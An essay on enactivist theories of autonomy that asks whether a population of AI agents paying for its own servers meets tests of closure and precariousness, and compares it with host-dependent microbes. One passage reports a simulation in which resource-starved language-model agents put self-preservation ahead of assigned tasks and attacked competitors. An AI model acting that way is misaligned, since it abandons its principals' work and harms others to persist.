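López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that an artificial system could have closure. They also separate autonomy from agency. When they remove sensing and responding from their mathematical model of a cell, the remaining organisation is still autonomous because it produces its own constraints, but it is not an agent because it can no longer adjust how it interacts with its environment.

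### Needful freedom

The philosopher Hans Jonas connected independence with need in his account of metabolism. An organism constantly replaces the matter it is made of, so it does not depend on any particular matter, but it must keep taking in more to survive. Jonas called this "needful freedom". A stone has neither the freedom nor the need, since it continues to exist as the same matter without taking in more.

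Jonas was working on this idea during the Second World War. In the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he wrote that the essence of life "is not identical with the matter of which it consists". Hverven (2021) describes Jonas's interpretation of metabolism, with its themes of freedom, self-concern and inner purpose, as a central inspiration for enactivists.

Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticises applying the word "freedom" to organisms in general. The word is misleading if it suggests choice, because a bacterium cannot decide to give up metabolism, but Jonas's idea requires only that an organism's form can outlast its current material. This freedom does not extend to the source of the material. A plant that has replaced every one of its atoms still depends on the same sun.

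### Does closure give a system a self?

A dependent system can therefore have closure. Enactivists also think that closure helps to give a system a self and norms of its own, but Villalobos and Ward dispute this. They argue that enactivism conflicts with the theory of autopoiesis from which it came. In *Mind in Life* (2007), the enactivist philosopher Evan Thompson held that closure brings about a self together with a world that matters to it. Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana, who also regarded organisms as closed systems but concluded that a living system operating as one has no inside or outside.

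Villalobos and Ward base their argument on the loop between sensing and moving. What a bacterium senses affects how it swims, and how it swims affects what it senses next. An observer can treat either as the beginning, but nothing in the loop comes first. They compare the loop to a circle, which has no starting point and, unlike an arrow, doesn't point anywhere. The loop runs through the environment, so the environment is one of its links, and the loop's structure gives no reason to say that the other links are directed towards it.

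Enactivists might answer that a bacterium responds to some things and not others, and that sugar counts as food because of how the bacterium is built. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame is selective too. It needs oxygen and doesn't use nitrogen, but nobody concludes that it seeks or values oxygen. They argue that if neither closure nor selectivity produces aims by itself, enactivists must explain why the two together would.

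Enactivists had begun to offer an explanation before Villalobos and Ward published this criticism. Thompson (2011) held that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for living being. Di Paolo and Thompson added precariousness to closure, then adaptivity, an ability that only some autonomous systems have. An adaptive system regulates its own processes according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for its survival. For example, a bacterium that runs short of sugar can swim elsewhere, unlike a flame, which goes out when it runs short of oxygen.

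Some experimental evidence supports this contrast. Di Paolo and Thompson cite research on species of bacteria that are attracted to certain foods but not to similar chemicals that excite their sensors but cannot be metabolised. Unlike a flame, these bacteria therefore move according to what a chemical does for their metabolism as well as whether they can detect it.

Enabling relations also separate a system's inside from its outside. The loop of sensing and moving runs through the environment, but a plant's closed network does not include the sun, because the plant does not enable the sun. An observer can find that boundary by stopping processes and does not have to choose it. Villalobos and Ward's argument is therefore stronger against closure in sensing and moving than against the closure of a cell or a plant.

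The candle flame remains a problem for Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. Its heat vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces the heat. Each process enables the other and would soon stop without it, so the flame seems to have both closure and precariousness. Mossio and Bich offer a way to exclude it in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, where they argue that a circular arrangement determines itself only if it consists of constraints that maintain one another. The wick channels melted wax to the flame, but the flame burns the wick and never rebuilds it. Closure of constraints is therefore the safer and more demanding test.

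It is harder to explain why survival should be good for the organism itself. Jonas starts from human experience. People know from the inside what it is like to care about staying alive, and they are organisms, so other organisms may share some of that concern. Villalobos and Ward, in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, call this inference anthropomorphic and think enactivists should either give it up or describe a kind of science that allows it.

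Two published commentaries defend enactivism. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* responds that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* responds that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the critics are open to the same accusation. The first response is more useful, because showing that both sides project human experience onto bacteria would not justify doing so. Adaptivity provides some scientific justification, since researchers can test whether a system responds to threats to its own survival, but whether responding in this way gives the system a point of view is still disputed.

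None of this supports the objection from dependence. Maturana agreed with the enactivists that organisms take in matter and energy from outside and are closed only in their organisation. If Villalobos and Ward are right, closure does not give a system norms of its own, whether or not it needs a supplier.

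## Does a population that earns its compute pass the enactivist test?

Di Paolo and Thompson find closed networks by stopping one process and recording what else stops. This procedure also works on processes that aren't chemical, so an observer can apply it to the hundred agents that sell translations and bug fixes. In this example, the agents pool their earnings, rent their servers by the day and have no other source of money.

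### The enabling graph

Four processes form a loop:

work → revenue → rent payments → running servers → work

If the agents stop working, customers have nothing to pay for. Without revenue, the agents run out of money and stop paying rent. The hosting company then switches off their servers, so the agents cannot work. Each of the four processes (work, customer payments, rent payments and hosting) depends on another in the loop and enables another, so together they have operational closure.

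Savings delay some of these effects. The hundred agents spend $120 a day on servers, so with $3,600 in the bank they could pay rent for thirty days after their last sale. An observer who stopped their sales for only a week would not see that the rent depends on revenue. The agents also pay a company to run the language model that chooses their actions. This adds a branch to the loop, because they need the model to work and must pay to keep using it.

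The agents also depend on outside businesses that don't depend on them. An electric grid powers the servers, chip factories make the processors, and a company trained the model. If all hundred agents vanished, the grid would deliver slightly less electricity and the factories would go on making chips. The loss would affect these businesses but not stop them, so they are outside the loop of processes that sustain one another, just as the sun sustains a plant without being part of it.

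The loop is therefore closed despite its outside suppliers. Its processes are also precarious if they would stop or run down without the loop's own support, even while all outside support continued. Whether they would depends on who pays the hosting company.

### Three ways to pay for a server

Suppose a charity pays the agents' server rent every month, however much they earn. If their sales stop, the servers keep running. The servers are therefore not precarious. The loop is also incomplete, because the agents' earnings do nothing to keep the servers running. The six OpenLife agents that Masumori and colleagues studied were in this position once the researchers gave them an allowance.

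Pay-as-you-go hosting gives a different result because the company switches off any server whose rent is unpaid. If the agents' work, revenue and payments stopped while the grid, the data centre, the model and the customers stayed in place, the servers would stop running the agents' programs, and no outsider would restart them. None of the four processes can continue without the others, so the population meets Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of an autonomous system.

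The tests of EternalSeedBox, a fleet of video-sharing servers, come close to testing this. The fleet kept going when it had income and ran out of money when it didn't, even though the marketplace was still there to rent it servers. However, the researchers simulated the income, so the tests show that the servers depended on money but not that the money depended on the fleet's work.

Suppose the hundred agents normally pay their own rent, but the owner of the hosting company is fond of them and would cover any shortfall indefinitely. From day to day, this population looks exactly like the one on pay-as-you-go hosting. But it is not precarious, because the owner would keep the servers running if its earnings stopped. The owner has the same effect as the device that could patch a bacterium's membrane.

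Not every kind of help has this effect. If an owner would pay for only one extra month, the servers remain precarious because the payment only postpones their shutdown. Money from other members of the population does not make the servers less precarious either, because their pooled earnings are part of the network that the test removes. The developers of Spore.fun, whose agents issue coins and pay rent, wrote patches to protect new coins from trading bots. These patches helped cover rent only by helping the agents raise their own money, just as sugar helps maintain a membrane only through metabolism.

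An operator that cuts off agents for non-payment therefore does more for a population's claim to autonomy than one that lets them stay without paying, because the threat of being cut off makes the servers depend on the agents' work. This weakens the objection from dependence, which treats the operator's power to end the supply as evidence against autonomy. But the point applies only to cut-offs for non-payment. If a company can close a profitable population's account regardless of what the agents earn, that power does not make the servers depend on their work.

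### Is non-payment a kind of decay?

A critic could say that a billing rule does not make the population precarious. A membrane falls apart by itself when metabolism stops, but a server with overdue rent still works, and it stops running the agents only because a person or a billing program switches it off. The company could abolish the rule at any time, and the population would then cease to be autonomous even though the agents had not changed.

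Abolishing the rule would change the result of the removal test before anything in the AI agents had changed, just as installing a repair device next to a bacterium changes the result before anything in the bacterium has changed. The problem is therefore not special to AI agents, and anyone who accepts the test has to accept that its results depend partly on the surroundings.

The difference between decaying and being switched off is more serious. Di Paolo and Thompson call precariousness "an unavoidable aspect of materiality", meaning that material processes run down without anything having to stop them. A programmer can write a function that makes the parts of a simulated organism decay, but they think this only approximates precariousness, because in a truly autonomous system whatever makes the function hold would itself be precarious. They suggest full autonomy may require a material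 system, and note that computers do not typically work this way. A billing program looks much like a decay function, because it keeps running whatever happens to the agents.

Unlike a decay function, a bill reflects a real cost. Computing uses electricity continuously, and a company that never charged for it would eventually close. The agents need a constant flow of energy, and they pay for their share through rent. But the grid would keep supplying the data centre after their money ran out, so whether they received any of that electricity would depend on the company's rule, not on physics.

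In *Every body's gotta eat*, a University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Nave (2022) illustrates the difference with a steam engine. If the engine works badly, its owners may melt it down to make candlestick holders, so in a sense its survival depends on its performance. But they may also put it in a museum, where it could last indefinitely without working. Nave concludes that the risk is not inherent to the engine. The hosting company has a similar choice about agents that cannot pay. It may wipe their files, or keep them for years and restart the agents when somebody pays.

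### A machine that looks for its own energy

Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, imagine a computer that could run out of energy without anyone switching it off. They begin with a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. They argue that a physical Turing machine has closure, because what it writes affects what it reads later. They also call it self-determining, because its response to a symbol depends on how it is built, so two different machines can read the same 0 and do different things.

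Designers usually keep a computer's power supply independent of its calculations, so that a wrong answer does not turn it off. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that this arrangement suits the users and is not part of what makes something a computer. They imagine a machine that moves about, runs on chemical energy, and calculates how to find more of it, so that its calculations and its energy supply depend on each other.

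Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude only that the machine would have some degree of precariousness, or something close to it, and that a precarious computer is therefore at least conceivable. Enactivists also connect precariousness with norms, purposes and individuation, but Villalobos and Dewhurst explicitly set these aside.

Their tests for closure and self-determination are also easy to pass. A thermostat has closure by their standard if its sensor and radiator are in the same house, because the radiator warms the air the sensor measures. Maturana held that every physical system determines its own responses, and gave a tape recorder as an example. The argument may therefore show that these two criteria are too weak, not that the machine is autonomous.

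The hundred agents resemble this machine, except that they look for money instead of chemical energy. A client can refuse to pay for a bad translation, so mistakes in the agents' work can eventually cut off their electricity.

Nave describes a much simpler system that also seems to pass: a robot playing swingball, in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball would hang still if the robot stopped hitting it, and the robot would have nothing to trigger its stroke if the ball stopped coming past. The two processes are closed and precarious, and they would also be adaptive if the robot adjusted for the wind. Nave denies that the pair is autonomous, because neither process helps to obtain the robot's electricity, and the robot and the ball would both stay intact without electricity. The hundred agents do pay for their own electricity, but their servers would also stay intact without it.

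National Grid's Electricity Control Centre, another of Nave's examples, is closer to the hundred agents. The centre balances supply and demand on the UK's power network, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed to balance them, there would be a blackout, and the centre would stop working once its backup generators ran down. Its future activity therefore depends on its present activity, just as the agents' work today earns the compute they need to work tomorrow. But its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout, and it could carry on as before once the power returned. A living cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, break down unless metabolism keeps replacing them.

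Surviving an interruption cannot be the whole difference, however. A dry seed can lie inactive for years and then grow. Nave lists seeds among the disputed cases of life, along with viruses and organisms that can suspend their metabolism. A stopped agent might be dormant like a seed, but unlike a plant, which produces its own seeds, the agents did not build their server.

Nave objects that Di Paolo and Thompson's definition covers activities but takes for granted the structures underlying them. In an organism, the activities also rebuild these structures, so each depends on the other. Nave therefore prefers Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints, which requires that the structures channelling a system's processes renew one another.

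### Does buying a server count as maintaining it?

A processor is a constraint on the agents' work. It channels electricity through calculations and is essentially unchanged afterwards, but it wears out over the years. A population that outlasts its processors needs a way to replace them. The agents' money pays for the replacements, so perhaps they maintain their servers by renting them.

Animals also obtain things they cannot make. People have to get vitamin C from food, and a hermit crab protects its body with a shell that a snail made. The shell is a lasting structure, like a server, and the crab moves into a bigger one as it grows. Earning the rent for a server could be another form of foraging, and it seems arbitrary to accept claws but not money as a means of getting what one needs.

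Moving between servers also gives a population something like the freedom Jonas saw in metabolism, where an organism's form outlasts its matter. EternalSeedBox, for example, outlasted many of its members.

Foraging is only part of what keeps an animal alive. The animal also digests its food and uses the products to rebuild its own enzymes and membranes, as the hermit crab does inside its borrowed shell. The agents receive a finished server and rebuild none of it. Their server is therefore more like the ready-made molecules that a repair device could insert into a bacterium's membrane than like the sugar a bacterium digests.

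Montévil and Mossio's definition favours this second view, because it says one constraint maintains another only if it channels a process that directly produces the features the other needs. The agents pay rent to the hosting company, which pays a technician to install a processor made in a factory. The factory's machines, not the agents' software, channel the production of the processor. Rent is also not much like a constraint, because the agents use it up when they pay.

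The servers might instead count as an outside constraint, like the dish that holds a bacterium's food. Nave accepts that an organism can depend on outside constraints that channel energy to it, but requires constraints between parts of the system to come from the system itself.

Nave gives the example of an automated digger that cuts a channel through crumbling soil. Water flows down the channel and turns a wheel. The wheel powers the digger, which keeps the channel open. The system renews the channel but not the digger or the wheel, so it lacks closure of constraints. For the hundred agents, the cables that bring power to the data centre could be outside constraints, but the servers could not be, because every step from finding a customer to paying the rent runs on them.

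The agents have a better claim to maintain their own software. A program is a constraint in that it channels what a computer does and is still there afterwards. It may stop working when a website changes or a company retires a model, even though the code itself does not decay. Agents that fix bugs for customers could also repair their own programs, and so renew constraints that would otherwise fail. EternalSeedBox does something simpler by copying its program to a new server.

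Software that earns its compute still runs on hardware that it does not renew. Nave similarly argues that even the most detailed simulation of metabolism is not a real metabolism unless the silicon itself depends on the energy flowing through it.

Renting a server therefore obtains a constraint without maintaining it. A population on pay-as-you-go hosting passes Di Paolo and Thompson's test but lacks closure of constraints, because its agents do not rebuild their servers. This would be true even if the hosting company could never close the account.

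### Do the arguments against language models apply?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models meet none of the three conditions for agency, partly because people maintain them and set their goals. They add that it is hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes.

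Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a model can often find its own mistakes if a user asks it to but does not notice them unprompted, and they take this as evidence that it has no norms of its own. They also report that developers now build such checks into "reasoning" models, which weakens this evidence.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are automata, which can carry out complex operations without supervision but cannot define their own identity or norms. Cuffari and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about current generative AI, again citing its dependence on people to exist and be maintained. In their view, newer products that carry out whole tasks, such as OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, still follow the user's intention.

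Needing human maintenance does not by itself rule out self-funding agents, however. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a hospital patient. The nurse provides the care, but the patient still has an identity and norms for that care to serve. They require an individual to produce itself or at least sustain itself. A population on pay-as-you-go hosting does part of the sustaining, since its servers would stop running it if it stopped earning.

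The argument still applies to the language model inside each agent. Another company runs that model for many customers, and the model's weights stay the same whether these agents make money or go bankrupt. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model's own activity does not directly affect it. That is true of the model but not of the population, which can lose its servers if it does its work badly.

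The risk of shutdown does not show that the agents have norms of their own. Masumori and colleagues call present-day agents sophisticated automation, because people define their tasks and other people judge the results. An autonomous agent would get its norms from what it needs to persist.

Masumori and colleagues also cite a simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. They suggest that such agents may already have the impulse to persist and mainly lack a place to act on it. Barandiaran and Almendros's account suggests instead that models can produce output that looks purposeful because they learn from texts by people who have purposes, even though the models need nothing themselves. The simulation does not rule this out, because agents that were only imitating stories about survival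 might also fight over scarce resources.

The agents can meet the condition of interactional asymmetry while using other people's electricity. Barandiaran and colleagues find it too narrow to require that an agent gather and manage the energy for its own actions. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird steers towards a target with slight movements of its wings. The hundred agents likewise use power that others generate, but choose which customers to approach and which jobs to take.

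### Is the population one agent or many?

A population might be an agent even if none of its members is. Stapleton and Froese distinguish three kinds of collective.

- A multi-agent system has many agents as its parts but is not an agent itself.
- A multi-system agent is an agent whose parts are not agents.
- A multi-agent agent is an agent whose parts are agents too, and this is what Stapleton and Froese mean by genuine collective agency.

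Engineers call a group of interacting programs a "multi-agent system", but Stapleton and Froese found that neither the group nor its programs are agents by the enactivist standard. They accept that designers could in principle create programs whose interactions produced a new agent, though this had not happened by 2015. The result would be a "multi-system agent", a single agent made of systems that are not themselves agents. The hundred agents could likewise form at most a multi-system agent, unless each of them also qualifies on its own.

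How the agents hold their money affects whether the population as a whole is a closed network, one whose earnings pay for the servers it needs to keep earning. If each of the hundred agents pays for its own server from its own wallet, each is a separate closed network and the population is not one. If they pool their earnings, the population becomes the closed network, because an agent that sells nothing can keep running on what the others earn, and all of them stop if the total stays too low for too long.

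Even a closed network is not necessarily an agent, as Stapleton and Froese show by comparing flocks with ant colonies. Simulated birds form a flock if each avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays close to the others. The flock is a real pattern, independent of any observer, and may even count as an individual. But Stapleton and Froese doubt that it has norms, because it cannot do better or worse by degrees. It exists if the birds follow the rules and does not exist otherwise.

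An ant colony's condition can get better or worse without the colony dying. Its food supply and temperature rise and fall, and the ants change their behaviour to keep both at levels the colony can survive. The ants are also so specialised that they cannot live alone, and some die defending the nest. Stapleton and Froese think such colonies may be the clearest case of an agent made up of agents. But they treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and a colony is less unified than an animal's body because it can move to a new site only if all the ants go there individually.

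The hundred agents' savings resemble a colony's food supply. The agents could respond to a fall in savings by raising their prices or shutting down their least profitable members. EternalSeedBox already regulates itself crudely by renting more servers only when it has enough money. A member about to shut down also passes on its money, somewhat as an ant dies for its colony.

In other respects, the hundred agents are more like a flock. Any of them could translate manuals alone, and the other ninety-nine would survive its loss. They would be more like an ant colony if some found customers, others did the translating and others kept the accounts, because then none could earn its compute alone.

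Ants also enforce their colony's boundary. They recognise members by chemical markers, and some specialise in guarding the entrances. The hundred agents, by contrast, belong together because somebody put them on one account. Stapleton and Froese do not think a boundary drawn by an outsider is enough to make something an individual.

The enabling graph may give a different boundary. Suppose one of the hundred agents never wins a job or helps the others. It runs on servers that they pay for, but nothing else would stop if it stopped, so it is outside the closed network even though it is on the account. If the others noticed this and stopped paying for it, they would be enforcing a boundary of their own.

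### Does the closed network include the operators?

The hosting company is not one of the hundred agents, but it could still be part of the closed network. Di Paolo and Thompson warn that such a network may turn out to be larger than it first seemed, although the smaller network remains closed. To check, an observer would remove the agents and see whether the company stopped operating. A large company would be almost unaffected. A company whose only customers were the agents would go out of business, so it would form a larger closed network with them.

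Even when the company is large, the smallest loop includes some of its activities. Rent keeps the servers running only because the company provides a service to tenants who pay, and work brings in revenue only because customers pay for finished jobs. If either practice stopped, the loop would break. The company as a whole is outside the network, since it would survive without the agents, but the service it provides them is inside. The network's boundary therefore includes some of the company's activities as well as the agents.

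If this network is an individual, it probably does not consist only of AI agents. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, raise a similar doubt about societies. They argue that trading programs that follow fixed strategies form a society of the firms that run them, because any collective pattern results from the firms' choices. In a society of AI agents, the agents themselves must make most of the decisions.

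EternalSeedBox would fail this requirement because its members follow fixed rules. The hundred agents could meet it because no person tells them what to do. But Lee and colleagues are concerned with who makes the decisions, whereas the enactivist test concerns which processes sustain one another. The agents could make every decision and still depend on a loop of processes that includes human actions.

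Closure of constraints would need a much larger network, including the technicians who replace the servers and the factories that make the chips, and all of these would have to depend on the agents in return. They do not, because the factories could sell their chips to someone else. If AI agents ever did so much industrial work that chip production would stop without them, the factories and the agents would depend on each other. The closed system would then be a whole economy of people, machines and software, with the agents as only one part. Even that might not qualify, because Montévil and Mossio require direct maintenance, a condition that already excludes their example of a group of hunters and cooks.

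## Are organisms any less dependent on what they did not make?

The usual reply to the objection from dependence is that organisms also live on things they did not make. Easy examples, such as a bacterium that needs sugar, may make this reply look stronger than it is. Some organisms rely on a host for all their energy, or for help in copying their genes, and others would starve within days if people stopped feeding them. Biologists disagree about whether the most dependent of these are organisms, so such cases better test how much dependence is compatible with autonomy.

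### Microbes that cannot make all their ingredients

Cells build their proteins from about twenty amino acids. A microbe that cannot make one of these is an auxotroph for that amino acid and must absorb it from its surroundings. Humans are auxotrophs for nine, which they get from food.

Ramoneda, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic and environmental distribution of bacterial amino acid auxotrophies*, analysed the genomes of 26,277 kinds of bacteria and estimated that 78.4% could make every amino acid. An earlier study of 949 genomes had put the share at 24%. One likely reason for the gap is that a bacterium can seem to lack a gene when it uses one that nobody has identified. Bacteria from ten genera looked dependent on outside amino acids from their genomes, but grew without them. Ramoneda and colleagues therefore counted a bacterium as dependent only if at least 40% of the genes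 for making an amino acid were missing. This rule missed about a fifth of the dependencies that laboratory tests had shown, so 78.4% may be a little too high.

Bacteria tend to lose the ability to make amino acids where amino acids are plentiful. Only 0.9% of cyanobacteria were auxotrophs (organisms that cannot make a compound they need), compared with 99.2% of the Tenericutes, a group that consists mostly of parasites living inside other cells. *Amino acid auxotrophies in human gut bacteria* found auxotrophs throughout the human colon, and communities with more of them tended to be more diverse and more stable. When researchers fed amino acids to *E. coli* in the laboratory, some of the bacteria lost the ability to make their own in under 2,000 generations and then outcompeted those that still could.

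Nobody doubts that these bacteria are organisms. The amino acids they absorb are only ingredients, which their own ribosomes must build into proteins. They therefore pass Di Paolo and Thompson's removal test, just as bacteria fed on sugar do.

### From symbiont to organelle

Some insects live on plant sap, which contains plenty of sugar but few amino acids. Many of them house bacteria in specialised cells, and these bacteria make some of the amino acids that the sap lacks. Such bacteria are endosymbionts, microbes that live inside another organism. Over millions of years, endosymbionts have lost genes they didn't need inside a host, so the size of a microbe's genome roughly indicates how much it still does for itself.

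The table runs from a free-living bacterium to the mitochondrion, a structure inside human cells that releases energy from food. The mitochondrion descends from a bacterium, but biologists now call it an organelle, a working part of a cell. The figures for *Buchnera* and *Carsonella* come from *The frontier between cell and organelle* (Tamames, Gil and colleagues, 2007), and those for *Vidania* come from *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026).

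| Microbe or organelle | Genome (base pairs) | Protein-coding genes | What biologists call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | about 4,600,000 | about 4,300 | An organism |
| JCVI-syn3.0, designed in a laboratory | 531,000 | 438 | A minimal living cell |
| *Buchnera* (strain BCc), in aphids | 422,000 | 362 | An organism that lives in a host |
| *Sukunaarchaeum*, in or on an unknown host | 238,000 | 189 | A cell, probably a parasite |
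| *Carsonella*, in psyllids | 159,662 | 182 | A bacterium, or something between a cell and an organelle |
| *Vidania* (smallest strain), in planthoppers | 50,141 | 68 | A bacterium very close to an organelle |
| Human mitochondrion | 16,569 | 13 | An organelle |

*Buchnera* depends completely on its aphid, and researchers cannot grow it outside the aphid. The strain in the table has one of the smallest *Buchnera* genomes. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* gives a range of 412,000 to 671,000 base pairs. The strain still has all the machinery to copy its DNA and make proteins from its genes. It also produces energy and makes most of the amino acids the aphid needs, though it has lost the genes for making tryptophan (an amino acid) and riboflavin (a vitamin). Tamames and colleagues think that a second bacterium may have taken over part of its role.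 They still treat *Buchnera* as a living cell because it can maintain itself, reproduce and evolve.

Tamames and colleagues reached a different verdict on *Carsonella*, concluding that its genome is not compatible with being a living organism and that *Carsonella* is turning into something between a cell and an organelle. To copy its DNA, a cell has to unwind the two strands, start a new strand alongside each, and join the pieces. *Carsonella*'s genes for the enzymes that unwind the strands and start the new ones are badly damaged, and its gene for the joining enzyme is missing. Of fifty ribosomal proteins that they considered essential, fifteen are also absent or degraded.

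*Carsonella* nevertheless multiplies. Nakabachi and Moran (2022), in *Extreme Polyploidy of Carsonella, an Organelle-Like Bacterium with a Drastically Reduced Genome*, counted about 60,000 copies of its genome in a single insect cell. Either it has working genes that nobody has recognised, or the insect supplies what it lacks. Tamames and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that *Carsonella* uses proteins the insect makes for its own mitochondria. Its reproduction also seems to follow the host's. According to *FtsZ-less prokaryotic cell division*, it has none of the known bacterial machinery for dividing, yet it multiplies in step with the insect cells that contain it.

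The bacterium *Vidania*, which lives in planthoppers, is even more dependent. Michalik and colleagues studied 149 planthopper species and found two strains of *Vidania* whose genomes have barely 50,000 base pairs each. Both strains make only one amino acid, phenylalanine, for their hosts. Neither has any of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome, a step in making every protein. The two strains reached this state independently, in insect lineages that separated about 263 million years ago, so such extreme dependence has evolved more than once. Even so, *Vidania* is not indispensable to planthoppers, since some have lost it and house fungi instead.

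### Endosymbionts that have no need to act

A sheltered microbe can also lose the ability to respond to its surroundings. Free-living bacteria have proteins called transcription factors that switch genes on or off as conditions change. *RNA polymerases in strict endosymbiont bacteria with extreme genome reduction* reports that bacteria that cannot live outside their hosts have lost all transcription factors of this kind.

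Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno discussed such bacteria in a 2008 paper, *Adaptivity: From Metabolism to Behavior*, and Stapleton and Froese build on it. Such a microbe can survive without moving while its surroundings meet all its needs, but it falls apart as soon as they provide less, because it cannot find better surroundings or adjust to worse ones. It may still have organisational autonomy, but it has little or no agency. A host can cause this lack of agency by supplying too much, even if it never threatens to stop.

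Stapleton and Froese also consider whether a body "confiscates" the agency of its cells by controlling when they grow and die. They suggest it need not, because a cell has its own tiny surroundings and may act within them, even though the body narrows its options. This could apply to a white blood cell that pursues bacteria, but it is harder to apply to *Carsonella*, which has lost the switches it would need to change what it does.

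*Carsonella* has also lost more basic abilities. It probably needs the insect's proteins to copy its genes and make its own proteins, whereas a cell that never needs to move can still build all its own parts. The insect's proteins are finished machinery, like the device that patches a bacterium's membrane, rather than ingredients like amino acids. They do work that a free-living cell would do for itself.

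### A microbe without a metabolism

*A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core* (Harada, Nishimura and colleagues, 2025) describes a microbe, *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, that has lost almost the opposite set of genes. It is an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles bacteria but has a separate evolutionary history. It has virtually no recognisable genes for metabolism, but it has kept those for copying its DNA and for turning genes into proteins. More than half of its protein-coding genes serve these purposes, according to ZME Science's *The strangest microbe ever found*.

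*Sukunaarchaeum* must therefore get its energy and building materials from another cell, but nobody knows which one. The researchers found its DNA while sequencing everything associated with a single plankton cell from the Pacific, and nobody has yet seen the microbe itself. It probably gives its host nothing in return. Cockerill (2026), in *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record*, reports that a quarter of the genome codes for large membrane proteins, and that the only other known parasitic archaea use similar proteins to invade their hosts.

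Some of its unfamiliar genes might still be metabolic, because the genome has evolved so fast that old genes may have changed beyond recognition. The microbial ecologist Puri López-García raises this possibility in Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025) but considers the chance slim.

If the genes really are gone, *Sukunaarchaeum* depends on others for energy and materials far more than *Carsonella* does, yet biologists are more willing to call it a cell. The University of Tsukuba's statement on the discovery, *栄養もエネルギーも自分でつくらない微生物「スクナ古細菌」を発見* (2026), explains why. On its account, mitochondria and chloroplasts are not independent cells because they leave the running and copying of their genes to the host, whereas *Sukunaarchaeum* does not. The microbiologist Tim Williams likewise says in Quanta Magazine that bacteria like *Carsonella* are becoming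 organelles, while *Sukunaarchaeum* has gone in the other direction. It is not a virus either, since viruses have no ribosomes and must use those of the cells they infect.

These biologists ask whether a microbe can reproduce itself, while enactivists are more concerned with whether it maintains itself. A mule, for example, is sterile but maintains its own body. Still, Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints gives a similar result here. In *Sukunaarchaeum*, ribosomes make the proteins that copy and read its genes, and those genes specify the parts of new ribosomes. Each of these structures channels the production of others, so they seem to renew one another. They work on energy and amino acids from the host, but closure does not require a system to produce those itself.

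The membrane is a weak point in this argument because it is also a constraint, and a cell without a metabolism presumably cannot make membrane fats. If *Sukunaarchaeum* takes in loose fats and arranges them with its own proteins, it maintains its boundary much as an auxotroph maintains its proteins, but not if it takes over finished pieces of the host's membrane. Settling this would require watching a living specimen.

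### Life as collaboration

The philosophers of biology John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley think autonomy is the wrong test for any of these microbes. In *Varieties of Living Things* (2009), they argue that life arises when entities that form lineages collaborate in metabolism. They count both cooperation and competition as collaboration, and treat the two as points on one continuum. They place viruses, organelles, symbionts and large animals on a single spectrum, with no sharp line between the living and the non-living. Biologists have often excluded the entities at one end from the living because they are not autonomous. Dupré and O'Malley object that this standard would count against large animals too, since they rely on many other organisms that live in and on them.

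The insect and its bacteria metabolise together, and on this account the living thing is the whole they form. So there is little point in asking whether *Carsonella* is alive by itself, and good reason not to dismiss a microbe as lifeless merely because it needs a partner.

Dupré and O'Malley's argument is less helpful to someone who wants to show that a dependent system is autonomous. They argue that autonomy matters less than biologists supposed, not that *Carsonella* has more of it than it seemed to have, and they look for functional wholes larger than the individual partners. Applied to the hundred agents, the same reasoning would lead us to consider the agents, their customers and the hosting company together. That larger whole would still not count as alive, because Dupré and O'Malley require metabolism as well as lineages. EternalSeedBox has a lineage of sorts, since it copies its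 program to new servers, but it does not metabolise.

### Organisms that people feed

These microbes depend on host organisms, whereas the hundred agents depend on people. Two organisms that people keep alive are a closer comparison.

One is JCVI-syn3.0, which Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute built in 2016. They started from the goat parasite *Mycoplasma mycoides*, made its genome from chemicals, and removed genes until almost all the rest were needed for life or for reasonably fast growth. The resulting cell has 473 genes, 438 of which code for proteins, and the team could not say what 149 of the 473 do. Michalik and colleagues cite this genome, without naming the cell, as the smallest designed genome that supports growth in a rich medium without other organisms.

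The medium supplies nearly all the small molecules the cell needs, including sugar, amino acids, vitamins, fatty acids, cholesterol and the building blocks of DNA. People keep the culture warm and free of other microbes. The cell breaks down the sugar for energy, makes its own proteins, assembles a membrane and copies its DNA, and a culture doubles in about three hours. The number of genes the cell needs depends on this support. For example, if the technicians left an amino acid out of the medium, the cell would need extra genes to make it.

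Biologists readily call syn3.0 a living cell, although people designed its genome and prepare its food. They are more cautious about SpudCell, a synthetic cell from the University of Minnesota assembled entirely from non-living chemicals. The Next Web's *Scientists built a cell from scratch that eats, divides and evolves* (2026) reports that SpudCell can feed, grow and divide, but that its makers do not claim it is alive. Both cells depend on a laboratory for food, so that dependence cannot explain why biologists judge them differently.

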